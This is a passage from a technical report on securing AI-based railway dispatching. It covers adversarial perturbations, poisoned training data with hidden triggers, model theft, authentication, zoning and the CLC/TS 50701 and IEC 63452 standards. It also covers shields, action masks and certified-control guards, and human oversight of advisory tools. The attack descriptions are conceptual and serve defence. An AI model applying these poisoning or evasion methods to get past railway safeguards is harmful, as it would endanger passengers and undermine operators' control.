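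This limit assumes that the software calculates the delays exactly. A learned policy usually has many inputs, and small changes to them may reverse its decision even when the order of trains matters a great deal. Suppose a policy scores "A first" 4 points above "B first", and a half-minute error in any one of 20 trains' reports moves the gap up or down by 0.25 points. Random errors of this size partly cancel and typically move the gap by about 1.1 points (0.25 × √20). An attacker who makes the same half-minute errors but picks the harmful direction for every train moves the gap by 5 points, which reverses the order.

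The attacker can find those directions by calculating the *gradient*, which indicates how strongly each input affects the result. The simplest such technique, the *fast gradient sign method*, changes every input by the same amount in a single step, each in the harmful direction. Schott and colleagues call gradient attacks the greatest threat to neural networks whose inner workings an attacker can see. Researchers developed these attacks to fool image classifiers, then found they worked equally well on reinforcement-learning programs.

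Changing 20 trains' position reports at once is harder than changing pixels in an image. An attacker who controls the positioning equipment on one train can falsify only that train's reports. Adding half a minute of error to every train's reports requires access to the central data, and anyone with that access can carry out simpler attacks.

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in autumn 2026 found no adversarial attack on a railway dispatching model. Somebody may have published one elsewhere, and suppliers may have run private tests. Finding none is not evidence that dispatching models resist such attacks, because it could equally mean that nobody has tried one.

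In the closest experiment, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method to alter what agents observe as they find their way across a simulated grid. In one illustrated run, agents with an ordinary policy moved erratically and reached one of their four goals. The experiment shows that false observations can badly disrupt a policy for moving many agents. It does not show how much they would delay trains, because the grid has no signals, timetable or interlocking. The fast gradient sign method may also understate the danger. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports that, on a simulated power grid, attackers trained by reinforcement learning revealed more weaknesses than gradient methods did.

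### Poisoned data, altered models and stolen copies

False reports affect a model while it is running, but an attacker can also interfere with its training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on these systems: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. *Data poisoning* means tampering with what a model learns from, which for dispatching could be recorded traffic, dispatchers' past decisions or the simulator.

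Poisoning requires access to the developers' data, which may be stored outside the control centre's protected network. The potential harm depends on the system's design. In ADA-PMB, poisoned records could produce bad hints, but the optimiser can ignore them. A reinforcement-learning policy has no such safeguard unless developers add one.

Poisoning can also leave a hidden trigger, so the policy works normally until a particular pattern of traffic appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If one traffic situation in a million contains it, 10,000 random tests have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

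Poisoning is a poor choice for an attacker who wants disruption, because the effect comes months later and retraining may remove it. It is better suited to secretly favouring certain trains. A dishonest insider could do this more simply by changing the priority weights in an optimiser, but an auditor would find that change more easily than a bias in a learned policy.

An attacker with access to software updates, for example through a supplier's account, could replace the model after it has been tested. The same access would probably let them change the ordinary code around the model, including the screen and the rules meant to block bad plans. Altering that code takes less skill than altering a neural network and can do at least as much harm. Switching off the supplier's service is simpler still, and a shutdown of this kind stopped trains in Denmark.

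Tampering with a supplier is attractive to attackers because one attack can reach many railways. Athar and colleagues point out that a shared supplier, password or update can cause failures in functions that appear independent. A backup copy of a policy would contain any fault built into the original.

A digital signature lets a control centre check that a model is the one the supplier released. It can't show that the supplier's training data were clean, or that no intruder was inside the supplier's network when the supplier signed the model. Keeping older versions of the model helps only if at least one of them dates from before the intrusion.

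An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, or by submitting many inputs and training an imitation on the outputs. The theft does not itself delay trains, but it helps the attacker prepare another attack. With the copy, the attacker can calculate gradients and test thousands of false reports without anyone in the control centre noticing. Using those reports against the railway still requires access to the live data.

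Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. An attacker could train a substitute model on public timetables and delay records, then test false reports on it. *Railway applications* (2025), a draft security standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes the design principle of assuming that secrets are not safe. For a dispatching model, this means testing it as if the attacker already had a copy.

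### Checking messages and separating networks

*Authentication* lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sender adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects the message if the code does not match. A time stamp or counter also lets the receiver detect old messages that someone has recorded and sent again. These checks would stop an attacker on the network from making train A appear five minutes closer to the junction. An attacker who had taken over the equipment that measures A's position could still do so, because that equipment would put a valid code on a false report.

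Rejecting a false message is not always enough to make a train stop in the right place. *Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* (2017) examines trains that stop at a platform using *balises*, devices on the track that send a passing train its position. A balise with false data made the train stop early. If the train only rejected the false message, it overshot the stopping point by 1.3 metres, just as if the balise had been missing. The train braked properly when it also used its own position estimate to infer that it had passed the balise.

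Dispatching software has to treat a rejected report as a missing one and plan with a more uncertain estimate. Otherwise, an attacker who cannot forge reports that the software accepts can still disrupt dispatching by sending reports that it rejects.

Older equipment often cannot authenticate messages, and railways keep it for decades. Athar and colleagues add that security measures can slow communication or complicate it, so engineers have to check that trains still receive their messages in time.

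A *plausibility check* compares a report with other evidence. If train A's reports put it three minutes from the junction but the track circuits show the nearest train eight minutes away, at least one source is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the sources are independent, as the failure on the Cambrian line showed. Two position reports calculated from the same satellite signal can contain the same error.

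The plausibility check limits the damage an attacker can do per conflict but does not prevent it, because the check must allow for normal differences between sources and an attacker can stay within that allowance. If the software accepts differences of up to two minutes, a false report can still add as much as four minutes to the conflict between A and B, by the 2ε rule. Reducing the allowance to half a minute lowers this limit to one minute but causes more false alarms.

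When a check fails, staff often cannot tell whether the cause is an attack or a fault. Developers would need data from real rail attacks to train a detector, but Athar and colleagues found that such data are scarce. In either case, staff can first stop using the report that failed the check. After a fault, other reports from the same source are probably still good, but after an attack staff should suspect them too.

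Railways also divide their networks into *zones* of systems with similar security needs, connected only through controlled links called *conduits*, so an intruder who gets into the ticketing system cannot move directly to the interlocking. An AI dispatching tool makes this separation harder because it works best with data from many sources, such as crew planning, vehicle maintenance and neighbouring control centres. In the Help Net Security interview *Where IT meets OT and railway cybersecurity gets harder* (2026), Jorge Aldegunde of the certification company DNV describes the border between office computers and operational equipment as an interface that somebody has to manage actively.

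The conduits an AI system needs depend on its authority. A tool that only makes recommendations needs data from the interlocking but doesn't need to send anything back, so engineers can install a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A system that sets routes also needs a path back to the interlocking that carries only valid route requests.

Known weaknesses may remain for some time, because a railway cannot stop trains whenever a supplier publishes a patch. Aldegunde recommends first finding out whether anyone could exploit the weakness and how serious the effect would be. If a patch exists, the railway installs it during planned maintenance. If not, it can isolate the equipment further, monitor it more closely or restrict its operation. Athar and colleagues describe another cause of delay: a patch changes software that assessors have already approved, and the weakness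 stays open while the railway waits for renewed approval.

### Training and filtering against attacks

*Adversarial training* exposes a policy to attacks while it learns. Another program searches for harmful input changes within a budget, and the policy adjusts to do as well as possible despite them. In simplified form, for one decision:

maximise over π the minimum of *R*(*s*, π(*s*′)) over all *s*′ with *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ ε

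In the grid run illustrated in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, agents trained this way reached all four goals under the same attack that had limited ordinary agents to one. Agents that combined adversarial training with smoothing, which makes a policy less sensitive to small input changes, also reached all four. Over many runs, this combined version outperformed the ordinary policy at every attack strength, both against two gradient-based attacks and against random noise. Two defences added to an already trained policy were much less useful, and their success rates were below 60 per cent even on clean inputs.

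However, adversarial training cannot make up for missing information. If A is reported four minutes late but the report may be wrong by two minutes either way, A may be two to six minutes late. Sending A first wastes at most two minutes, while sending B first could waste six. Sending A first is therefore still the best choice, as in the ordinary calculation, and an attacker can still cause the two-minute loss. Training can remove needless sensitivity from a policy, but establishing where A is requires a second source of information.

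The types of attack used in training, and their maximum size, also matter. A policy trained on reports that are wrong by up to two minutes has not been trained on five-minute errors or on a track falsely shown as closed. Wu and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, and that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed against the best current defences. Adversarial training would also have to be repeated each time the policy is retrained for a new timetable.

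An *ensemble* combines several defences or models. Mohan and colleagues tested one on a simulated car in motorway traffic. Three filters separately processed the attacked input before it reached the driving policy. One added random noise, another rebuilt the input from patterns learned in normal traffic, and the third kept only its main features. The policy then used the average of the three outputs. The table shows results over 100 runs in each of two traffic scenarios.

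| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, one filter | 6.57–7.15 | 0.24–0.26 | 7.83–8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The ensemble almost restored normal driving in the merging scenario. On the highway it recovered only 60 per cent of the normal reward, and the car still crashed three times as often as without an attack. Real attacks may also be harder to defend against than the ones tested. Mohan and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method and calculated each attack against the driving policy alone. An attacker who knew about the filters could search for changes that still work after filtering.

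The collision rates do not apply to railways, where the interlocking can prevent a bad decision from causing a crash. The filters would also need changes for dispatching, because averaging makes sense for estimated delays but not for "track open" and "track closed". A railway could use such filters for delays and positions, and check closures directly against the interlocking.

Another technique, *defensive distillation*, trains a second model to imitate the first in the hope that its decisions will change less abruptly. Schott and colleagues report that some attacks still succeed, including ones that do not require access to the model's internals.

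### The status of CLC/TS 50701 and IEC 63452

Two documents set out how to protect railway systems against attacks, and neither is yet a full international standard. One is CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification, which is less binding than a standard. It adapts IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, to the railway and fits the security work into the usual stages of a railway safety project. Work on it began in July 2017 and it was published in July 2021, according to a conference presentation by Benoliel (2023). The current version is from 2023.

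The European committee offered its specification to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as a basis for a worldwide standard, IEC 63452. The standard was due in July 2025 under Benoliel's schedule, but voting on a 283-page draft did not close until October 2025, and the project was approved to move to a final draft on 7 November, according to the status record for IEC's *Railway applications*. A standards catalogue lists 15 February 2027 as the forecast date for European publication. In July 2026, the German standards institute issued the 2025 text as a national draft, DIN's *Railway applications* (2026).

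The 2025 draft is marked as subject to change and not for use as a reference. For now, a railway buying an AI traffic management system can write CLC/TS 50701 into the contract and use the draft to anticipate the final standard. Sherwood-Hale (2026), in *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde*, reports that the draft is already being tried out on the driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic. Aldegunde, who helps to write the standard, expects a cyber-attack to cause far more severe disruption there than on a line with drivers. He is talking about driverless trains, but an AI system that sets routes raises a similar concern if the control room no longer has enough staff to take over.

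IEC 62443 grades protection in four *security levels*. According to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility rail cyber-security certified*, they range from protection against accidental violations to resistance against attacks by a state. Safety integrity levels (SILs) also run from 1 to 4, so the two scales are easy to confuse. Unlike equipment failures, attacks have no natural rate per hour, because an attacker who has found a working method can repeat it at will. A SIL 4 interlocking is therefore not automatically secure. The draft has an annex on how the two scales relate.

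The draft requires a *cybersecurity case*, a documented argument that a system is secure enough for its use. It also requires that security measures not interfere with essential functions, which would rule out a login screen that locks a signaller out during an emergency. The British standards body BSI notes in its description of the scope that the draft does not set requirements for the safety case. The draft does give guidance on how security and safety relate.

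None of the draft's ten main chapters is devoted to machine learning. Its general method of identifying threats, dividing the system into zones and managing suppliers still applies. But a team that works only from familiar threats to networks and equipment could easily leave out poisoned training data or a stolen policy. The railway itself has to add these threats to the risk assessment and repeat the assessment when the supplier retrains the model.

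## Checks that block unsafe commands

Better training and tighter network security make bad decisions rarer, but no practical amount of testing can show that a large trained policy never makes one. A railway can still use such a policy if the AI only proposes movements and a simpler component refuses the dangerous ones. Engineers then need a strict proof only for the simpler component. RAILS, an EU research project on AI in railways, recommends a similar split, which CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes as using "safety envelopes" to separate perception from safety-critical tasks.

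Cai and Wu (2013) explain in *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System* that a checker is easier to verify than the software it checks because it is usually small, consists mostly of logical conditions and contains few algorithms. The software has to forecast when trains A and B will arrive before it can choose the better order, whereas the checker can refuse a second train just by establishing that the single track is occupied.

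The interlocking is a guard of this kind, but it checks each request only against the current state of the track. It has no information about where the trains will go next, so it cannot prevent a deadlock.

Railways can add checks for dangers outside the interlocking's logic. The interlocking does not treat trains on neighbouring tracks as conflicting, but some trains should not pass each other between stations, for example if one carries an extra-wide load. *基于CTC系统的列车区间交会风险防控方法研究* (高, 白 and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this risk in China's centralised traffic control. Stations exchange their plans for adjacent lines, and the software uses these plans to block risky meetings when it sets routes. The paper reports that the method worked in experiments and was compatible with the existing system.

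### Masking forbidden actions

An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before a policy chooses. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and *m*(*a*, *s*) is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones, the masked policy is

π′(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) *m*(*a*, *s*) / Σ_*b* π(*b* | *s*) *m*(*b*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. Suppose the policy gives "let A in" 50 per cent, "let B in" 30 per cent and "hold both" 20 per cent, but a closure blocks B's approach. The mask sets B's share to zero, and the other two rise to 71 and 29 per cent. If the mask forbids every action, the sum is zero and the software needs a default, such as holding both trains.

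Developers also use masks for reasons unrelated to safety. *Flatland-RL* (2020) tested a mask that removed an unnecessary "do nothing" action and any turns the track does not allow, to limit the policy to real choices. An assessor therefore has to check which actions a mask removes.

Instead of masking an action, developers can penalise it during training. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that when the penalties were too strict, trains could learn that it was best never to enter the network. Masking avoids this problem, but a policy trained with a mask never encounters the consequences of a forbidden action, so it may choose that action if a software update leaves out the mask. Approval should therefore cover the mask as well as the policy.

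### Checking a whole plan for deadlock

A mask that checks only one step ahead would miss the deadlock described earlier, in which two eastbound trains fill the passing place on a single-track line and a westbound train leaves the eastern end. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) points out that one wrong decision of this kind can be irreversible.

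One remedy is to count trains. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (2018) examines an algorithm for software that guides metro-style trains through a network. Engineers identify critical sections and set a limit *L* on the number of trains in each. The software keeps the current count *R* and allows a move only if

*R* + *c* ≤ *L*

where *c* is +1 if the move counts as entering the section, −1 if it counts as leaving and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example there are eight trains and the limit is seven, so the last train has to wait outside.

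For the single-track line, the critical section could be the passing place together with the track to its east, with a limit of two trains. The two eastbound trains reach that limit, so the westbound train has to wait. But the rule also stops some harmless moves. If one eastbound train is on the eastern track and another is in the passing place, a third eastbound train could safely pull in beside the second, but the software holds it back because the count would be three.

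An optimiser that plans 20 minutes ahead can miss a deadlock that occurs after 25, and counting does not fix this. *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems* (2021) fixes this by requiring every plan to end in a *safe state*, from which all trains can still reach their terminals. If the trains have followed the plan so far, the next run of the optimiser always has at least one workable solution, which is to finish the old plan and continue from its safe state. A plan that ends with the westbound train facing two eastbound ones would fail this test.

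The proof assumes that terminals have unlimited room, but real stations can fill up, as NS found at Utrecht and Schiphol in 2022. A railway that uses this check has to include the number of platforms and sidings in its definition of a safe state.

### Shields built from a formal model

A *shield* is a runtime guard that engineers derive from a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the possible states of the railway and the moves between them. They also write down a rule, such as "no deadlock". A program then starts with all states that obey the rule and removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. If *W* is the set that remains, the shield allows

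{*a* : every state that can follow *s* after action *a* is in *W*}

On the single-track line, the program removes the state in which the three trains block each other. The shield then rejects the command "let the westbound train leave" while two eastbound trains are in the passing place, but it allows the third eastbound train that the counting rule held back. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) calls such a shield maximally permissive, because it allows every action that does not lead to a violation.

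Engineers can install a shield in front of the AI system, where it supplies a list of safe choices, as a mask does, or behind it, where it replaces unsafe choices. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) says that a shield behind the AI system must ensure that the result obeys the safety rule and must intervene only when safety would otherwise be at risk. The replacement may still cause a lot of delay, so a dispatching system should record each intervention and notify staff.

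A shield does not depend on how the AI system learned its policy, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) emphasises. The proof behind a railway's shield therefore remains valid when developers retrain the policy for a new timetable. The paper reports that agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without one in all its tests. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. Railways are well placed to build one because they already keep detailed track data for their interlockings. If the track layout changes, developers have to update the model and calculate the shield again.

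The number of states is a harder problem. Twenty trains that can each be in any of 50 sections have 50²⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁴. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposes calculating the safety of upcoming actions while the system runs, before each decision is due, instead of analysing every state in advance. But if there is only time to search ten minutes ahead, the check will again miss later deadlocks.

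Another approach divides the safety checks among the trains. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *contracts*, which require one train to give way to another, to enforce a network-wide rule against deadlock. It includes a single-track test in the Flatland simulator, but every move in that test has a fixed outcome once the scenario is generated, so the test is weak evidence of how the method handles unexpected breakdowns.

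When breakdowns are possible, even the best action may carry some risk. A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Suppose the two available actions have chances of 97 and 90 per cent. An absolute threshold of 99 per cent blocks both and leaves the control room with no permitted action. A relative threshold of 95 per cent of the best value, or 92.15 per cent, allows only the better action. A relative threshold always allows at least one action, but that action could be dangerous if every option is risky. A railway would therefore also need an absolute limit and a procedure for when the shield blocks everything.

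### Certified control and the KI-LOK results

Under *certified control*, the AI system must supply evidence, called a certificate, for each output, and a conventional program accepts the output only if the certificate meets a written specification. KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for driverless trains, tested this on camera images.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) uses three signs from shunting yards. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three show a pair of half-circles and differ only in their angle, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees. A neural network finds a sign and sends the image, the sign type and a box marking the sign's position to a checker. The checker looks inside the box for two separate shapes of similar size and orientation, and accepts the sign if their angle is within 18 degrees of the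 expected angle.

Real pictures of these signs were scarce, so Roßbach and Leuschel distorted a few base images and pasted them onto views from train cabs. This gave them 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all signs that the system detects. The table shows the results for three network sizes, before and after the check.

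| Network | Wrong detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.47 |

The checker removed all but 5 of 14,086 wrong detections, but it also rejected 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network took to find the sign. Dirty or partly hidden signs may fit the specification less well than the generated signs. The checker was itself an unverified prototype.

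After the check, the networks still missed about half the signs, because the check only examines detections and cannot catch a sign the network overlooks. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a shield with a map of the signals. The shield ignores detections where the map shows no signal and stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one.

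Each run simulated a train crossing a small shunting yard, with video images chosen to match the train's position and the state of the signals. A run ended when something dangerous happened or the train could go no further. The table gives the results of 500 runs for each combination.

| Guards | Average distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
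| Certificate checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield, and checker except for stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The perfect score without guards is meaningless because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, so the train halted almost at once. The shield alone gave the best useful result, but 86 of its 500 runs still ended in a dangerous situation.

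Adding the checker for all signals raised that number to 185. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that changed to stop after the network had correctly identified them as permitting movement. The checker sometimes rejected the correct detection of the stop signal, and by then the shield no longer applied, so the train ran past the signal. Exempting stop signals from the checker removed most of the increase, and the remaining difference from the shield alone could be due to chance.

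### What carries over to dispatching

The KI-LOK error rates apply to cameras on trains, so they do not predict how often a guard would wrongly accept or reject a dispatching plan. The method should suit dispatching better than image recognition, because engineers can specify a conflict-free plan exactly. For "let train A go first", the certificate could state that A occupies the single track from 10:03 to 10:10 and that B enters at 10:10. The checker then only has to confirm that the times don't overlap and that they allow each train enough time to run through and clear the section.

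Checking a plan takes much less work than finding one. Thirty independent conflicts have about a billion possible combinations of train orders, but checking a finished plan takes only 30 comparisons. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek et al., 2022) proposes that schedules generated by game-based AI algorithms should come with certificates that allow this kind of check.

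Combining two KI-LOK guards did harm, and the same could happen in a dispatching system. Suppose the system has a filter that discards implausible position reports and a deadlock check that counts trains. If the filter discards the only report from a train, the count will be one too low and the check may let in one train too many. Each guard could still pass its own tests, so the railway has to test them together.

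Omissions need the same treatment as in the 2024 experiment. A guard that checks only recommendations will do nothing if the AI system overlooks the conflict between A and B. If the guard also has the timetable and the latest train positions, it can raise an alarm when two trains approach the single track and the AI system has made no recommendation.

### Harms that a guard accepts

With A expected at 10:03 and B at 10:05, the guard rejects any plan that puts both trains on the single track at the same time. It accepts a plan that sends A first, with eight minutes of total delay, or one that sends B first, with twelve. If A is half an hour late, the guard will still accept a plan that makes B wait for it, since that breaks no rule, even though it causes 62 minutes of delay instead of 30.

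A railway could add a rule that limits delay, such as rejecting any plan that causes at least ten minutes more delay than first come, first served. This would catch the 32 minutes of avoidable delay, but only if the forecast for A is correct. It could also block a good plan that accepts a delay at one junction to prevent a longer one elsewhere. A warning is therefore more suitable than a block.

The guard can also accept plans that endanger people, if its rules or data leave something out.

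| Harm | Why the guard accepts the plan | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A crowded train waits 40 minutes in a tunnel | The rules treat a stationary train as safe | Tunnel locations, passenger numbers and a limit on waiting time |
| A train passes a work site too fast | The speed restriction is missing from the guard's data | A separate record of restrictions |
| A train takes a track where people are working | Nobody has entered the work site | A link to the track workers' protection system |
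| Pedestrians climb over closed level-crossing barriers | The rules cover only trains | Closure times and a limit on them |

The restriction lost on the Cambrian line is an example of the second case, and no improvement to the rules would have helped there.

Rules covering all these harms can't always be satisfied together. If one rule forbids holding a train in the tunnel and another forbids sending it into an occupied section, the guard cannot satisfy both once the train is in the tunnel and the next section is occupied. Engineers have to rank the rules, with collision protection first, or apply the tunnel rule earlier, while the train can still wait at a station.

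### When the guard itself fails

Letting a guard refuse dangerous commands is a weak defence if the guard can wrongly accept one. The collision near Wenzhou in eastern China on 23 July 2011 shows that railway signalling can fail in this way. It killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*

The official report, published that December, blamed serious design flaws in the signalling and train control equipment, poor management and the mishandling of a lightning strike. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the report, a fuse failed in a signal assembly, which appears to have disabled the track circuit detection, and a signal showed a false green. Defective signalling stopped train D3115 on the affected track. Its driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio, and the control centre's display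 wrongly showed the track as clear. The dispatcher authorised train D301 to proceed. After more than seven minutes, D3115 moved again and reappeared on the display when it entered the next track circuit, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

Engineers would answer the objection with *fail-safe* design. A fail-safe unit with a failed fuse would have shown the track as occupied and the signal as red, just as a track circuit with a broken wire does. Cai and Wu, citing the official report, write that the software did not correctly implement its fail-safe measures in abnormal conditions. The accident is therefore evidence of a bad implementation rather than a flaw in the principle. It is also a reason to test a guard with its inputs disconnected and its power supplies interrupted.

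How much protection a guard provides also depends on whether it fails independently of the AI system. Suppose the AI system proposes a dangerous movement in 1 of 1,000 decisions and the guard wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 of those. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10 million decisions, or about once in 137 years at 200 decisions a day. Now suppose that in 1 of 100,000 decisions, faulty track data make both the AI system and the guard treat an occupied track as free. Dangerous movements then get through about every 500 days, however well engineers have verified the guard's logic.

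Cai and Wu propose a monitor that locates trains by satellite instead of by track circuit. It would warn of likely collisions and check dispatchers' instructions before they are issued. Such a monitor might have shown train D3115 when the track circuit did not. Cai and Wu report no trials, and they acknowledge that the monitor could lose its signal or give false warnings. They also argue that its failure would leave existing safety unchanged, but this is true only if dispatchers have not come to rely on its warnings.

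Backup equipment can introduce new faults. On 18 March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong during tests of a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan Line. EMSD, the government department that investigated, found that a programming error had left a standby controller without data about a crossover track. When the standby took over, train protection no longer kept two trains from entering the crossover at the same time. The standby was a non-standard addition, and the contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover it. A backup safety check therefore needs the same analysis as the original, and that analysis should include the switchover.

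Seisenberger and colleagues note that the programs engineers use to verify models mathematically can also contain bugs, so they recommend having these programs produce certificates that a small, separately verified program can check. Another check is to build the same model in several tools and compare the results. For the metro algorithm with eight trains, every tool should find 1,636,535 possible states, so a different count indicates an error.

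These measures greatly reduce the risk from faults that engineers have identified. They protect much less against hazards that nobody wrote down, because independent guards built to the same incomplete requirements will all miss them. Dong's *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China* found that before the Wenzhou accident nobody had analysed the hazards systematically and the safety requirements were very vague. Fail-safe equipment also stops trains, which leaves staff working in degraded mode. At Wenzhou, the driver of D3115 was trying to override his train protection to continue, as the dispatcher had told him to do at red signals. Most of the guards described here no longer apply in that situation.

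### The price of a strict guard

A guard that stops all trains would prevent every collision but make the railway useless. A less strict guard can also reduce capacity. If it adds a two-minute buffer between trains on the single track, one can enter every nine minutes instead of every seven, which cuts the maximum by 22 per cent, from about 8.6 trains an hour to 6.7. If eight trains an hour are due, the line can handle them without the buffer, but with it the queue would grow by four trains every three hours.

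Castagna and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the Flatland simulator. A deadlock-avoidance rule reduced deadlocks but led to more cancelled trains than a greedy method without the rule. In light traffic, a conventional planner cancelled no trains when there were 7 and fewer than 5 per cent when there were 10, but sending them all out at once made deadlocks more likely.

A strict guard can also make the railway less safe. It can cause more queues, which leave more trains waiting between stations, and if it often rejects sensible plans, staff have a reason to bypass it. The Tsuen Wan collision and the KI-LOK simulations show that adding protection does not always reduce risk.

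Before installing a guard, a railway can run it on recorded traffic, and engineers can count and examine the movements it would have blocked. If a movement was safe, they can look for a more precise rule, such as one that takes account of which way trains are travelling in a passing place. If the movement was dangerous but happened not to cause an accident, blocking it would have been correct. The recordings should include days of severe disruption, when the guard will intervene most often and the railway has the least spare capacity.

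## The dispatcher as a safeguard

If a guard accepts every conflict-free plan, someone else has to reject the poor ones. With an advisory tool, that person is the dispatcher, and people often argue that such a tool is safe because a human makes the decision. While the interlocking works, a poor decision mostly causes delay, but in degraded mode the dispatcher may be the only protection left.

### What it takes to reject a recommendation

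Suppose the software again expects train A to reach the single-track section at 10:03, but A will actually arrive at 10:08. The software recommends sending A ahead of train B, which would cause 18 minutes of total delay instead of 12.

The dispatcher needs time to reject the advice. If the recommendation appears at 10:02 alongside three other conflicts, nobody is likely to examine it before the signal setter has to set a route. The dispatcher also needs information from outside the tool. A screen that uses the same forecast will also show A due at 10:03, whereas the track circuits or a call to A's driver would show that it is still several kilometres away. The dispatcher needs the skill to judge the advice, which here means knowing roughly how late A has to be before B should go first. Finally, the dispatcher needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as under the rules. If managers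 judge the tool by how many recommendations staff accept, every refusal counts against the dispatcher.

If each of these conditions holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four hold about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). They are probably not independent, because heavy traffic leaves less time to look for other information and to think. The failures will therefore tend to occur together, during disruption.

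### ADA-PMB's telephone calls and planned buttons

ADA-PMB shows its recommendations in a separate window, so the dispatcher has to find the trains by number in the central control system before telephoning the signal setter. Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory and report, without giving figures, that recommendations are not carried out, especially in very stressful situations with many conflicts. DB InfraGO developed the tool for these situations.

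As a rough estimate, a dispatcher who needs a minute to find and judge a conflict and another minute and a half for the call can handle 24 recommendations an hour. If 40 arrive, at least 16 get no response.

DB InfraGO plans to build ADA-PMB into its new central control system, PRISMA. A warning symbol will mark a conflict on the dispatcher's normal display, and clicking it will show ADA-PMB's recommendation, for example that a fast train running three minutes late should overtake a slower one. If the dispatcher accepts, the recommendation goes to the signal setter, who can also accept or reject it. The two need to talk only if they disagree. ADA-PMB would return in stages, only after PRISMA goes live.

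The second acceptance is useful because the two people know different things. Dispatchers often oversee long corridors, while signal setters do the safety-related work in a small area that they know well. If each rejected 80 per cent of bad recommendations and they judged independently, only 4 per cent would get past both. But if the signal setter assumed that the dispatcher had already checked, and rejected only 20 per cent of the bad recommendations that the dispatcher let through, 16 per cent would get past both.

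The new display also changes how an overloaded dispatcher might respond. At present, an overloaded dispatcher ignores the tool, and the trains run as they would have without it. Once accepting takes one click, accepting everything may be the quickest way to clear the screen. Zieger and Richta report no test of how many bad recommendations staff would accept with the new display. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the present window collect anonymous opinions but don't show whether a dispatcher has caught an error. DB InfraGO could keep the telephone call for movements in degraded mode, where a wrong acceptance matters most.

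### Signallers and automatic route setting

British signallers have worked with *automatic route setting* (ARS) since the 1980s. ARS sets routes from the timetable and uses programmed rules to decide which late train goes first. Unlike an AI adviser, it does not learn, and it sets routes without waiting for the signaller's approval. Signallers who disagree have to step in before it sets the route, but ARS does not show them which route it will set next.

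Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, used a training simulator to test six signallers with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. Each worked the same half-hour of traffic three times, once with ARS, once with fixed routes that repeat automatically until the signaller changes them, and once by hand. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

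| Average result | ARS | Fixed automatic routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Timetable score | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Minutes spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

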